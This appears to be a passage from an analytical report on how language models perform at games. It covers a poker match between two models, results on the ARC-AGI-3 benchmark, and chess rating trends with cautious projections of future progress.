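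One result suggests that language models have a lot of room to improve at poker. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 118 matches to 82. If luck has the same effect per hand as in the Libratus match, a model that wins 59 percent of 100-hand matches has an edge of about 32 big blinds per hundred hands, more than twice what Libratus had over the professionals. With a sample of 200 matches, the edge could be anywhere from about 8 to 57. If both models played close to a Nash equilibrium, neither could have an edge of 32, so at least one of them probably played poorly.

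### Unfamiliar games

Any language model's training data includes many pages about chess and poker. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark instead uses interactive games that are new to the player, who has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

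The games test what ordinary people can do without training, so this rise took place at the lower levels of skill. Nobody has spent years mastering these games, so there is no champion to compare a model with, and a score of 100 percent does not mean superhuman play. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so any new benchmark of this kind will start with low scores. The very low starting score therefore does not show that reaching beginner level is the hardest stage of improvement.

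### Nine months above strong amateur level

General models reached about strong amateur level at chess with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so the record covers only nine months of the final stretch. In Game Arena's ratings, models gained 384 points in the ten months from o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 333 in the nine months from there to Gemini 4 Carbon, or about 37 points a month in both periods. On the independent list, the best rating rose 844 points in the first period but only 65 in the second, for the same three models. Game Arena deserves more weight because its margins of error are about 40 points per model, while the list's are wide enough to include a gain of 333 in the second period.

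Chess engines historically gained about that much in a year. At 37 points a month, language models would reach the highest human rating in another 13 to 20 months, but nine months of data are a weak basis for assuming the pace will hold.

Even if a language model reaches world-champion level, that won't show that the last steps are easy for a system that has to discover them. People and engines have already reached that level, and language models can train on their games, commentary and analysis. Queen came close to the median grandmaster's rating by drawing on Leela, and *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports grandmaster-level chess from a language model trained on board games and given search. A company that wanted a champion-level chess model could probably use the same methods.

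The effects of compute and new ideas are also hard to separate, because companies seldom publish how much compute or chess data went into a model. The clearest effect of a new method is at low levels of play, where training models to reason turned ones that could hardly finish a game into ones that beat random play. Training models to reason may also have taken them past the level that imitation alone had reached, since the best result without it is still GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's, at about club level. This fits the claim, raised in the 2025 argument over language models, that imitation slows progress near ordinary human ability, but the companies may also have added better chess data.
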